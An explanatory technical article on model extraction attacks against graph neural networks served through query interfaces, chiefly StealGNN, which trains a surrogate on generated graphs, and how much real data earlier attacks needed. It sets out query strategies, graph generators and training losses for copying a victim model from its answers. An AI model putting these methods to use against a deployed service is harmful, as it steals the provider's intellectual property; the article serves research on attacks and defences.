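# Extracting graph neural networks with synthetic graphs, and how much real data those graphs replace

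## What does it mean to extract a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Papers that cite one another form a graph, and so do the users of a social network or products that customers buy together. Companies use GNNs to recommend products and predict the properties of molecules, and cloud providers now offer trained GNNs through public interfaces, as Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *GraphIP-Bench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. The customer sends an input and gets a prediction back, while the model stays on the provider's server.

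In a model extraction attack on this arrangement, the attacker poses as a customer, collects predictions from the model under attack (the victim), and trains a second model (the surrogate) on them until it behaves much like the victim. Earlier attacks on GNNs required some real data, meaning node features, edges or whole graphs from the victim's training data or from the same distribution. *Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes StealGNN, an attack that queries the victim only with graphs generated by a program. The paper also estimates how much real data would have worked equally well for the attacker.

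### Graphs and message passing

A GNN takes a graph with *n* nodes as two tables of numbers. The feature matrix *X* has one row per node and *d* columns. If the nodes are scientific papers, each row might record which words occur in that paper. The adjacency matrix *A* has *n* rows and *n* columns, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else.

The model combines the two tables by message passing. Each layer computes a new value for every node from the node's current value and those of its neighbours. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) describes at least eight existing models in this common form, with one function that computes the messages and another that updates the node.

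Take three papers, *a*, *b* and *c*, with a single feature each: 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. One edge joins *a* to *b* and another joins *a* to *c*, so that

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a layer replaces each node's number with the average of that number and its neighbours' numbers, and the model then assigns class 1 to values above 0.5 and class 0 to the rest.

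| Node | Feature | Output with both edges | Output without the edge *a*–*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.3 | 0.60, class 1 | 0.45, class 0 |
| *b* | 0.6 | 0.45, class 0 | 0.45, class 0 |
| *c* | 0.9 | 0.60, class 1 | 0.90, class 1 |

Without the edge *a*–*c*, node *a* changes class although its own feature is the same. With a second layer of averaging, removing that edge also lowers the value of *b* from 0.525 to 0.45, so *b* changes class even though the edge does not touch it. After *K* layers, a node's output depends on everything within *K* steps of it.

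A real GNN also has weights, which it learns in training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, write the two-layer version of a common type, the graph convolutional network (GCN), as

$$f(A, X) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big).$$

Here *Â* is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, rescaled by the number of edges at each node. Multiplying by it is roughly equivalent to the averaging in the example. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities over the classes. The sizes of the weight matrices *W* depend on the number of features and classes, not on *n*. A trained GCN can therefore process any graph whose nodes have *d* features, including a synthetic one, and StealGNN relies on this. Its experiments also include GAT victims,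 which learn how much attention to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE victims, which sample neighbours and learn how to combine them.

### What the victim predicts

GNN services differ in what they predict. Node classification predicts a class for each node, such as the research field of a paper. Link prediction estimates whether an edge exists between two nodes. Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule. It needs an extra step after message passing that Gilmer and colleagues call the readout, a function that combines all the node values into a single vector regardless of the order of the nodes. StealGNN's experiments cover node classification and link prediction.

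Graph neural networks can be used in two settings, which differ in whether the nodes to be classified are present during training. *Graph Learning and Its Advancements on Large Language Models* (2022) defines the transductive setting as one where training and testing use the same graph but separate sets of labels. Training therefore includes the features and edges of the nodes to be classified, but not their labels. In the inductive setting, the model has to handle nodes or entire graphs that were absent from training. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), who introduced GraphSAGE in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, argued that production systems need inductive models because their graphs keep growing, as when Reddit gets new posts or YouTube gets new users and videos. The same architecture can work in both settings. GCNs began as transductive models but also work inductively,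 according to the survey *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020).

The distinction between inductive and transductive settings matters to an attacker who invents graphs, because the service must accept graphs from outside. The attacker can't submit an invented graph to a service that only answers queries about nodes in its own fixed graph. Zhuang and colleagues use the inductive setting for their main node-classification results and report transductive results in an appendix.

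### Query, record, train

The attack itself has three steps.

1. The attacker sends the victim a graph, or some nodes with their edges.
2. The attacker stores each input together with the victim's answer.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate on these pairs, treating the victim's answers as if they were the correct labels.

Step 3 needs a measure of how far the surrogate is from the victim's answers, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. For *N* nodes and *C* classes,

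$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{C} y_{ik}\,\log p_{ik},$$

where *y* is the victim's answer and *p* the surrogate's probability. (Zhuang and colleagues sum over the nodes without dividing by *N*.) If the victim names class 2 for a node and the surrogate gives class 2 a probability of 0.6, that node adds −log 0.6, about 0.51, to the sum. At a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.11. Training adjusts the surrogate's weights in small steps that lower the total.

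All this assumes black-box access, meaning that the attacker sees the victim's inputs and outputs but doesn't know its weights or architecture. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of detail in the output, from only the name of the most likely class to the raw scores for every class. The two that matter most here are the hard label, which names only the predicted class, and the soft label, which gives a probability for every class. With three classes, a hard label might be (0, 1, 0) where the soft label is (0.05, 0.55, 0.40). Only the soft label shows that the prediction was close. StealGNN works with hard labels, which its paper describes as the most challenging case.

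The procedure closely resembles knowledge distillation, a standard way to compress a large model by training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". In distillation, the same people usually own both models, so nothing is stolen. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, showed how much a student can learn from the teacher's probabilities. Their large network for handwritten digits made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities. They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training material. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6% of them after a correction to one bias term. Presumably it had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the teacher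 gave to "3" on images of other digits.

That result is relevant to extraction without real data because the student learned about inputs it never saw. But it depended on soft labels. An attacker with hard labels learns about a class only from queries that the victim assigns to it, or from where the regions of neighbouring classes end.

### Accuracy and fidelity

There are two ways to judge a surrogate, and they can disagree. Accuracy is the share of test items on which the surrogate gives the true label. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same label as the victim, right or wrong. For *N* test nodes with true labels *y*, victim labels *v* and surrogate labels *s*,

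$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i = y_i], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i = v_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not. Ten nodes with two classes, P and Q, are enough to separate the measures:

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
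| True label | P | P | P | P | P | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | – | – |
| Victim | P | P | P | P | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | P | 80% | – |
| Surrogate 1 | P | P | P | P | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | P | 80% | 100% |
| Surrogate 2 | Q | P | P | P | P | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | 90% | 70% |

Surrogate 2 is more accurate than Surrogate 1 but matches the victim less closely. It corrects both of the victim's mistakes (nodes 5 and 10) and makes one of its own (node 1). Its fidelity is lower because it disagrees with the victim on all three nodes.

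Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other. If the victim is right on 80% of nodes and the surrogate on 90%, both must be right on at least 70%, so fidelity cannot fall below 70%. It cannot exceed 90%, because one model is right and the other wrong on at least 10% of nodes. The two accuracies don't show where fidelity falls between those limits.

Whether the attacker wants an accurate surrogate or one that agrees closely with the victim depends on the purpose. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that does the job without paying for it, so the surrogate should be accurate, and reproducing the victim's errors doesn't help. In reconnaissance, the attacker uses the surrogate to prepare a later attack. One such attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a wrong prediction. The attacker searches for them on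 the surrogate and then tries them on the victim, and more of them work on the victim when the two models agree closely. Another is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the victim's training data.

Neither purpose requires the victim's actual weights. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the surrogate performs similarly to the victim, even if its weights or entire structure differ. Perfect fidelity is also a misleading standard for a surrogate that learns from the victim's answers. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained surrogates of a clothing-image classifier, giving the attacker the exact details of the victim's training. The models agreed on only 93.4% of test images, because training involves random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Fixing those choices raised agreement to just 93.7%. These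 figures come from one image dataset, on which the base accuracy was about 90%, so they don't establish a limit for graphs. They do suggest that the last few points of missing fidelity may be due to chance in training rather than poor queries.

### What a count of queries leaves out

For image classifiers, the number of queries largely describes an attack. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023), for example, defines an extraction attack by a fidelity target and a query budget. For graphs, the number of queries is not enough, because each query has two parts. The edges determine which neighbours send messages, and the features determine what the messages contain. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a query budget alone does not specify what information a graph attacker can use.

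Three attackers who each obtain labels for 100 nodes can hold very different amounts of real data. One has the nodes' real features and edges, another has the real features but guesses the edges, and the third makes up both. Wu and colleagues give realistic examples of partial knowledge: friendships on a social network may be public while personal interests stay private, or an attacker may get hold of profiles in a financial network without the transactions between them. They describe an attacker's knowledge along three dimensions: the features, the edges and a shadow graph, which is separate real data from the same domain as the victim's. *GraphIP-Bench* instead sorts attacks into four regimes: features and edges, features only, edges only, and neither.

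Query counts are also ambiguous, because a single query may contain one node or a graph of several hundred. If the victim model labels every node in the graph, "100 queries" can mean 100 labels or many thousands.

### The four datasets

StealGNN's node-classification experiments use four public graphs, with these sizes as Zhuang and colleagues give them:

| Dataset | Classes | Features per node | Nodes | Edges |
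|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 1,433 | 2,485 | 5,069 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 500 | 19,717 | 44,324 |
| Amazon Computers | 10 | 767 | 13,381 | 245,778 |
| OGB-Arxiv | 40 | 128 | 169,343 | 1,166,243 |

Cora, Pubmed and OGB-Arxiv are citation networks, in which nodes are papers and edges are citations. Amazon Computers links products that customers buy together. It is much denser, and its average node has about 37 edges, compared with about 4 in Cora. Versions of these datasets differ somewhat, so two papers' results on "Cora" may come from slightly different graphs. Zhao and colleagues list 2,708 nodes for Cora and 13,752 for Amazon Computers, while the smaller counts reported elsewhere probably cover only the largest connected piece of each graph. Zhao and colleagues also list only 667,793 edges for OGB-Arxiv.

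Only a small part of the three smaller graphs serves as labelled training data. In their main experiments, Zhuang and colleagues draw 20 labelled nodes per class, or 140 nodes for Cora, 60 for Pubmed and 200 for Amazon Computers. The OGB-Arxiv training set has about 90,000. A tenth of the labelled training nodes is therefore 6 papers in Pubmed and about 9,000 in OGB-Arxiv.

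## How much real data do attacks need when they query with real graphs?

Most extraction attacks on GNNs query the victim with real graphs or altered copies of them. These attacks are hard to compare because some reduce the amount of real data the attacker needs, while others reduce the number of queries. This section measures real data by the number of nodes whose real features or edges the attacker has, and queries by the number of nodes for which the attacker gets the victim's predictions. An attacker who crawls 10,000 profiles from a social network and requests predictions for 100 of them makes few queries but has a lot of real data. The attacker can use the other 9,900 profiles to choose which nodes to query, to supply neighbours for those nodes, and to train part of the surrogate.

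### Starting from one neighbourhood

In *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks*, DeFazio and Ramesh (2019) gave the attacker only one node of the graph, its neighbours and their neighbours. The victim models were two-layer GCNs for Cora and Pubmed. In ten trials on Cora, the neighbourhood averaged 45.9 nodes, or 1.7% of the graph.

Forty-six papers don't cover seven research fields well, so the attacker rewrites them. To make a sample for one field, the attacker chooses how many words each paper gets from the range typical of that field, then draws the words according to how often they appear in it. The attacker then links every paper in the neighbourhood to every other. Without those edges, papers three and four steps from the centre, which the attacker can't change, would have more influence on the victim's predictions. The victim labels the rewritten papers, and the attacker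 repeats the process for the other fields, then trains a GCN on all the samples as separate pieces of one large graph.

With ten samples per class, fidelity over all of Cora averaged 77%. It ranged from 64%, for a neighbourhood of 11 nodes, to 80%. More samples could make up for a small neighbourhood. For one of 13 nodes, fidelity rose from 36% with one sample per class to 82% with 100.

Both counts are larger than they seem. Seventy samples averaging 45.9 nodes come to about 3,200 answers, more than the number of nodes in Cora. The word frequencies are also real data, and DeFazio and Ramesh apparently computed them from the labelled dataset. They concede that good frequencies might be unrealistic or expensive to get for a network with 1,000 classes. The attack is in a sense already partly synthetic, since the attacker invents most of the features and edges in the queries and needs real data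 mainly for the statistics used to generate them.

### What features, edges and a shadow graph are worth

Wu and colleagues tested the three kinds of knowledge in their taxonomy with seven attacks, numbered 0 to 6. In Attacks 0, 1 and 2, the victim is a GCN trained on the entire graph, and the attacker gets hard labels for about 25% of the nodes, or about 680 labels for Cora and 4,900 for Pubmed. The owners trained these victims with far fewer labels, 140 for Cora and 60 for Pubmed.

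In Attack-0, the attacker knows the features of the queried nodes and all edges within two steps of them. The features of the surrounding nodes are missing, and the attacker estimates them from known features nearby:

$$x'_i = \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{x_j}{n D_j} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{x_j}{m D_j}.$$

The first sum covers the *n* known nodes one step away, and the second covers the *m* known nodes two steps away. *D* is a node's number of edges, so nodes with more edges count for less. *α* sets the balance between the two sums. On Cora, filling in the immediate neighbours this way raised fidelity from 86.9% to 89.6%.

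The Attack-1 attacker has the features of the queried nodes but no edges. The Attack-2 attacker knows every edge in the graph but no features, and so represents each node by a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its position in the list. A surrogate trained on these rows can label the nodes of that graph but cannot label new ones.

Attacks 3 to 6 add a shadow graph about as large as the victim's own, complete with true labels. These are the fidelities, with Citeseer as a third citation network:

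| Attack | What the attacker holds | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Features of 25% of nodes, nearby edges | 89.6% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| 1 | Features of 25% of nodes | 82.5% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| 2 | All edges, no features | 80.9% | 60.2% | 72.8% |
| 3 | Shadow graph only | 79.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| 4 | Shadow graph, features and nearby edges of 10% of nodes | 79.0% | 73.6% | 83.7% |
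| 5 | Shadow graph, features of 10% of nodes | 80.7% | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| 6 | Shadow graph, all edges | 79.1% | 73.1% | 81.3% |

Features were worth more than edges on all three datasets, though on Cora the difference was under two points. The last four rows do not continue the first three, because Wu and colleagues trained a different victim for them on only part of the graph. (For Pubmed they give that part as 1,408 nodes and also as about 50%, which can't both be right for a graph of 19,717 nodes.)

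In Attack-3, the attacker trains on the shadow graph's true labels and never queries the victim, so the attack is ordinary training on similar data. The Cora surrogate was 80.9% accurate, against 81.6% for the victim, and agreed with the victim on 79.0% of test nodes. Adding the victim's answers for another 10% of the nodes (Attack-4) gained nothing on Cora and about two points on the other two datasets. Fidelity near 80% on these graphs is therefore weak evidence of copying, since two models that learn the same task independently may agree that often.

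### Inferring edges from features

For Attack-1, Wu and colleagues inferred the missing edges with a method from 2019 called Learning Discrete Structures (LDS). It assigns every possible edge between two nodes *i* and *j* a probability *θ<sub>ij</sub>*. For 680 nodes that makes about 230,000 probabilities, and LDS learns them together with the weights *w* of a GNN:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim \mathrm{Ber}(\theta)}\big[L_{\text{val}}(w_\theta, A)\big], \qquad w_\theta = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim \mathrm{Ber}(\theta)}\big[L_{\text{train}}(w, A)\big].$$

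The right-hand part draws random graphs *A*, including each edge with its current probability, and trains the GNN on them using some of the labelled nodes. The left-hand part measures the GNN's error on labelled nodes held back from training, then raises the probability of edges that reduce this error and lowers the probability of edges that increase it. In an attack, the labels are the victim model's outputs.

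The attacker looks only for edges that help with classification and never finds out whether two papers really cite each other. This can work because linked nodes in these networks tend to have similar features and belong to the same class. Wu and colleagues found that, compared with a plain neural network that ignores edges, using the inferred edges raised fidelity from 59.0% to 82.5% on Cora, from 63.2% to 75.4% on Citeseer and from 76.1% to 85.7% on Pubmed.

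That is still 3 to 9 points below Attack-0, probably in part because the victim computes its answers on the real edges, while the attacker trains the surrogate on guessed ones. If a paper's predicted class depends on a citation that the guessed graph lacks, the surrogate has to learn that class without the citation. An attacker in the inductive setting can avoid this mismatch by submitting the guessed graph itself, so that victim and surrogate use the same edges.

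### A query graph larger than the training set

Shen, He and colleagues took that approach in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2022). Their victims were GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN models (GIN, the graph isomorphism network, adds up its neighbours' values instead of averaging them). They split each of six datasets at random, with 20% of the nodes for training the victim, 30% for the attacker's query graph and 50% for testing. The attacker therefore holds 1.5 times as many nodes as the victim trained on, which for Pubmed is about 5,900 against 3,900. The attacker queries all of its nodes, so it receives as many answers as it has nodes.

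Before querying, an attacker without edges builds a graph by linking each node to the 24 nodes with the most similar features, then refines it with a method called IDGL. IDGL trains a GNN on the current edges, links nodes if the vectors the GNN computes for them are similar enough, and repeats. Its loss combines classification errors with a penalty that controls how smooth, connected and sparse the graph is. In one test on Citeseer, the surrogate's accuracy was 41.1% with random edges, 73.7% with the nearest-neighbour graph and 87.9% after refinement.

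Shen and colleagues also varied what the victim returns for a node:

- a soft label;
- an embedding, the list of 64, 128 or 256 numbers that represents the node inside the model before classification;
- a pair of coordinates from t-SNE, a program that arranges embeddings on a flat map so that people can look at them.

With GraphSAGE as both victim and surrogate, fidelity on Pubmed was 92.4% for soft labels, 94.1% for embeddings and 88.8% for coordinates. Fidelity for coordinates was much lower on Citeseer, at 70.7%. The attacker without edges did just as well on Pubmed, with 92.8%, 94.1% and 89.3%. No experiments used hard labels.

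The attacker first trains the surrogate's GNN to reproduce the victim's responses, then freezes it and trains a small classifier on top using the query graph's true labels. Shen and colleagues assume the attacker has these labels, which is generous, because someone with 5,900 correctly labelled Pubmed papers could train a decent classifier without any victim, much as in Attack-3. Shen and colleagues compare their Pubmed results with the 81.8% of Attack-3, but that figure comes from a different victim and a different split of the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the victim's responses contributed.

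Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, noticed that the official code drew test nodes from the whole dataset, so some of them also appeared in the victim's training set or the query graph. When they repeated the experiments with separate sets, the GIN victim's accuracy on Pubmed was 84.4%, compared with the 92.4% reported by Shen and colleagues. Fidelity with soft labels and real edges hardly changed (91.4%, previously 90.3%), but without real edges it fell from 90.8% to 82.0%. On Citeseer, the attacker without real edges still did better than the one with them, by 85.3% to 79.4%. Refined guesses can evidently replace real edges on some graphs, but the original Pubmed result was too optimistic.

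Podhajski and colleagues also proposed an attack that reuses each of the victim's responses with many altered versions of the query graph. Each version has some features masked and some edges dropped or changed. The attacker trains the surrogate on these versions to give each node a vector close to the victim's response for that node and far from the responses for other nodes.

On Citeseer, with a GIN victim that returned soft labels or embeddings, this approach matched the best surrogate of Shen and colleagues with half the queries. The query graph shrank from 30% of the dataset (1,270 nodes) to about 15% (630 nodes), so the attacker needed less real data as well as fewer queries. When the victim returned t-SNE coordinates, two of the three surrogate types still needed close to 30%.

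Shen and colleagues had seen something similar on Pubmed. When they cut the query graph from 27% of the nodes to 3% (about 590 papers), the accuracy of a surrogate trained on embeddings fell only from 87.0% to 83.9%. That experiment presumably had overlapping test data too, but it suggests that the attack needed far less than the 30% used in their main results.

### A hundred answers and a large graph

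Since 2025, researchers have cut the number of answers much further, but the attacker still needs as much data. In *CEGA* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who has the features and edges of a whole pool of candidate nodes from the victim's graph. The attacker requests between 2 and 20 answers per class, in small batches. After each batch, the attacker retrains an interim surrogate and ranks the remaining candidates on three scores.

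One score is PageRank, which is high for nodes that many well-connected nodes link to. Another is the uncertainty of the interim surrogate, measured as entropy:

$$H(v) = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_{vk}\,\log p_{vk}.$$

If the surrogate gives a node's three possible classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08, and querying that node is likely to improve the surrogate more. The last score favours nodes unlike those already queried. PageRank counts most in the early batches, when the interim surrogate is still poor and its uncertainty is not very informative.

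Twenty answers per class comes to 100 for Coauthor-Physics, a network of 34,493 physicists linked by joint papers, and fidelity there was 95.8%. On DBLP, a publication network with four classes, 80 answers gave 78.5% fidelity. Wang and colleagues define the victim's answers as soft labels.

Choosing the nodes at random gave 93.2% and 73.9% with the same query budget. Across the six datasets in the study, careful selection added 2 to 5 points. An attacker who picked 20 nodes per class at random could therefore get most of the fidelity, provided they also had the pool's features and edges.

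*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) uses hard labels and similarly small budgets. It splits the surrogate into a body, which turns each node and its surroundings into an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a class and is the only part trained on the victim's labels.

In the inductive setting, Podhajski and colleagues leave the body untrained, with its random starting weights. This works better than one might expect because message passing mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours whatever the weights are, and nodes with different surroundings usually still get different embeddings. They cite an earlier result on Reddit posts, where a classifier on top of a random GCN reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for a trained GCN.

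In the transductive setting the difference is larger (69.3% against 82.3% on Cora), so there the attacker trains the body by self-supervised learning, which uses features and edges but no labels. For instance, the attacker might hide some features and train the body to compensate for the missing ones. Self-supervised learning needs no queries, but it needs real data.

The attacker chooses its queries by grouping all the embeddings into one cluster per query and asking about the node nearest the centre of each cluster. With 100 queries to a GraphSAGE victim, fidelity was 92.7% on the physics network, 89.8% on Amazon Photo, 82.7% on Reddit, 79.2% on a network of computer scientists and 73.6% on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles. Choosing queries this way raised fidelity by 2 to 6 points over choosing them at random.

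The transductive results show more directly what unlabelled data contributes. A surrogate trained only on ten answers from a GAT victim on Cora had a fidelity of 39.0%. Self-supervised training of the body raised it to 56.3%, and choosing the ten nodes by cluster raised it to 69.6%. Since the number of answers stayed at ten, the extra 31 points came from real features and edges that the attacker already held. The averages cover only three runs and vary by several points.

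Podhajski and colleagues report 91% accuracy on the physics network with 100 queries, and say that earlier methods needed about 5,000 to match it. Much of this fifty-fold saving seems to come from the choice of surrogate, because in their own comparison the method of Shen and colleagues reached 90.6% with 100 queries once it used the same kind of surrogate. That method did have the victim's embeddings to learn from, so the new attack still works with less informative answers. The experimental setup doesn't state what share of each dataset the attacker's graph contains, so the number of queries doesn't show how much real data the attack needs.

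In the table, "share held" is a share of all nodes in the dataset, and the number of answers is for the dataset in the last column. The victims and datasets differ, so a gap of a few points between rows means little.

| Method | Real features | Real edges | Share held | Answers bought | Label type | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFazio and Ramesh, 2019 | One neighbourhood, word frequencies per class | One neighbourhood | 1.7%, plus the frequencies | About 3,200 | Soft or hard | 77% (Cora) |
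| Wu and colleagues, 2022, Attack-0 | Yes | Yes, within two steps | 25% | About 680 | Hard | 89.6% (Cora) |
| Attack-1 | Yes | No | 25% | About 680 | Hard | 82.5% (Cora) |
| Attack-2 | No | Yes | All edges | About 680 | Hard | 80.9% (Cora) |
| Shen and colleagues, 2022, as rerun in 2024 | Yes, with true labels | Yes | 30% | About 5,900 | Soft | 91.4% (Pubmed) |
| The same without edges | Yes, with true labels | No | 30% | About 5,900 | Soft | 82.0% (Pubmed) |
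| Podhajski and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, with true labels | Yes | 30% | About 5,900 | Soft | 89.6% (Pubmed) |
| The same without edges | Yes, with true labels | No | 30% | About 5,900 | Soft | 88.4% (Pubmed) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | A pool from the victim's graph | 100 | Soft | 95.8% (Physics) |
| Podhajski and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not stated | 100 | Hard | 92.7% (Physics) |

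## How can a surrogate be trained on generated graphs alone?

All the attacks so far start from real features or edges. An attacker with neither could send the victim random numbers, which sometimes works for an easy task. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) sent random images to a classifier of house-number photographs and trained a surrogate that was over 84% accurate. But on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, got only 10% accuracy from random images, no better than guessing.

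Both groups then trained a generator, a neural network that turns random noise into queries, to produce inputs on which the surrogate still disagrees with the victim. StealGNN adapts this idea from image models to graphs, along with a two-surrogate variant from *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023). Zhuang and colleagues point out that earlier methods for training one GNN from another without data needed the original GNN's gradients. A gradient lists how much a result changes when each number used to compute it changes slightly, and a paying customer can't compute it for a model on someone else's server.

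### From noise to a graph

The generator starts from *z*, a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A network called the feature generator turns *z* into a feature matrix with *n* rows, one per node, and *d* columns. Its last operation, the hyperbolic tangent, keeps every entry between −1 and 1. The attacker has to match *d* to the victim model's input size but can choose *n*. Zhuang and colleagues tried 5 to 400 nodes on Cora and Pubmed. They got satisfactory accuracy with 50 and settled on 250. For Cora, one generated graph therefore has 250 × 1,433 = 358,250 feature values.

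StealGNN has three ways of adding edges to these nodes.

**Self-loops only.** Each node links only to itself. In the GCN formula given earlier, *Â* becomes the identity matrix and drops out, which leaves

$$f(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big).$$

Without edges, a GCN is an ordinary neural network that classifies each node by its own features. An attacker who queries only isolated nodes never sees the effect of a neighbour, but a GCN uses the same weights with or without neighbours, so a surrogate that matches the victim on isolated nodes may also match it on connected ones. This is less obvious for a GraphSAGE victim, which also learns how to combine a node with its neighbours, because isolated nodes reveal little about how it does so.

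**Cosine similarity.** The attacker links two nodes if their features point in similar directions. For nodes *i* and *j* with feature rows *F<sub>i</sub>* and *F<sub>j</sub>*,

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{F_i \cdot F_j}{\lVert F_i\rVert\,\lVert F_j\rVert},$$

and there is an edge when this number exceeds a threshold *τ*, which Zhuang and colleagues set to 0.1. Take three nodes with the features (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). All three rows have length 1, so the denominator is 1 for every pair.

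| Pair | Calculation | Similarity | Edge at *τ* = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 + 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 + 0 | −0.6 | No |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 | 0 | No |

The graph has one edge, and the node with features (−0.6, 0.8) stays isolated.

The surrogate's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold, which Zhuang and colleagues varied from 0.005 to 0.11 on Cora and Amazon Computers. Lower thresholds made the graph denser and the surrogate less accurate, while above 0.11 there were almost no edges and accuracy fell sharply. The range is so narrow because long lists of random numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, so their similarity is close to zero. If Cora's 1,433 generated features were independent random numbers centred on zero, the similarities would have a standard deviation of about 0.026. Of the 31,125 possible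 pairs among 250 nodes, about 13,000 would then exceed 0.005, but only two or three would exceed 0.1. A generator's features needn't be independent, so the graphs used in the experiments may have had more edges.

A lack of edges can't fully explain the drop above 0.11, at least on Cora. Every node has a similarity of 1 with itself, so a cosine graph becomes a self-loop graph when the threshold is too high. Yet the self-loop attack on Cora was about as accurate as the cosine attack at its best threshold.

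**A learned adjacency matrix.** Here the attacker treats every entry of the adjacency matrix as a number to learn, which makes 62,500 numbers for 250 nodes. The raw matrix *Ã* may contain negative entries, and the value from *i* to *j* may differ from the value from *j* to *i*. StealGNN repairs both problems with

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,D^{-1/2}\big(P(\tilde A) + P(\tilde A)^{T}\big)D^{-1/2}.$$

The function *P* removes negative values, adding the transposed matrix makes the edges symmetric, and *D* rescales the edges by each node's total edge weight. If *P* sets negative values to 0, a pair of nodes with raw values 0.6 and −0.2 gets an edge weight of (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 before rescaling.

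To learn useful entries without real data, StealGNN borrows a denoising task. It sets a random share of the feature values to zero and trains another GNN, *H*, to restore them from the damaged features *F̃* and the edges:

$$L_{\text{denoise}} = \frac{1}{|F_{\text{idx}}|}\sum_{i \in F_{\text{idx}}}\big(F_i - H(\tilde F, A)_i\big)^2.$$

The sum covers only the hidden values. Suppose a node's hidden value was 0.9 and its neighbours have 0.8 and 1.0 in the same column. Averaging the neighbours restores the value exactly. If the neighbours have −0.5 instead, the average is −0.5, which is far from the hidden value. The task therefore favours edges between nodes with similar features, which citation networks also tend to have. But StealGNN trains the feature generator on this loss too, so it could also reduce the error by generating features that are easy to guess.

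Zhuang and colleagues found that the learned matrix was the most effective of the three overall, and they credit the diversity of its graphs. That explanation is doubtful because the matrix doesn't depend on *z* or on the features, so all graphs generated at a given point in training have the same edges. The edges change only when training updates the matrix, whereas the cosine method can give different edges for every *z*.

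Nothing in these procedures makes the graphs resemble real citations or purchases. According to *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), the typical data-free generator produces graphs that are valid in structure but differ in distribution from the victim's private data. Similarly, the images that Rosenthal and colleagues generated looked nothing like the photographs the victim was trained on, but their surrogates still learned from them.

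### The training game

The surrogate learns as in any other extraction attack, by lowering the cross-entropy between its predictions and the victim's hard labels. The generator's loss, in two of StealGNN's three versions, is the same quantity with the sign reversed. Training the surrogate reduces its disagreement with the victim, and training the generator increases it:

$$\min_{M_S}\,\max_{M_G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}\Big[D\big(M_V(M_G(z)),\, M_S(M_G(z))\big)\Big].$$

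*M<sub>G</sub>* is the generator, *M<sub>V</sub>* the victim and *M<sub>S</sub>* the surrogate. *D* measures the disagreement between the victim and the surrogate, and 𝔼 is the average over the random noise.

Disagreement between the surrogate and the victim is useful because it gives the surrogate more to learn. Suppose the victim puts a node in class 2. If the surrogate already gives class 2 a probability of 0.99, the node adds only 0.01 to the loss, and training on it changes almost nothing. If the surrogate gives class 2 a probability of 0.2, the node adds 1.61, and training on it changes the surrogate much more. If the generator weren't trained to produce disagreement, the attacker could use most of its queries on nodes that both models classify alike.

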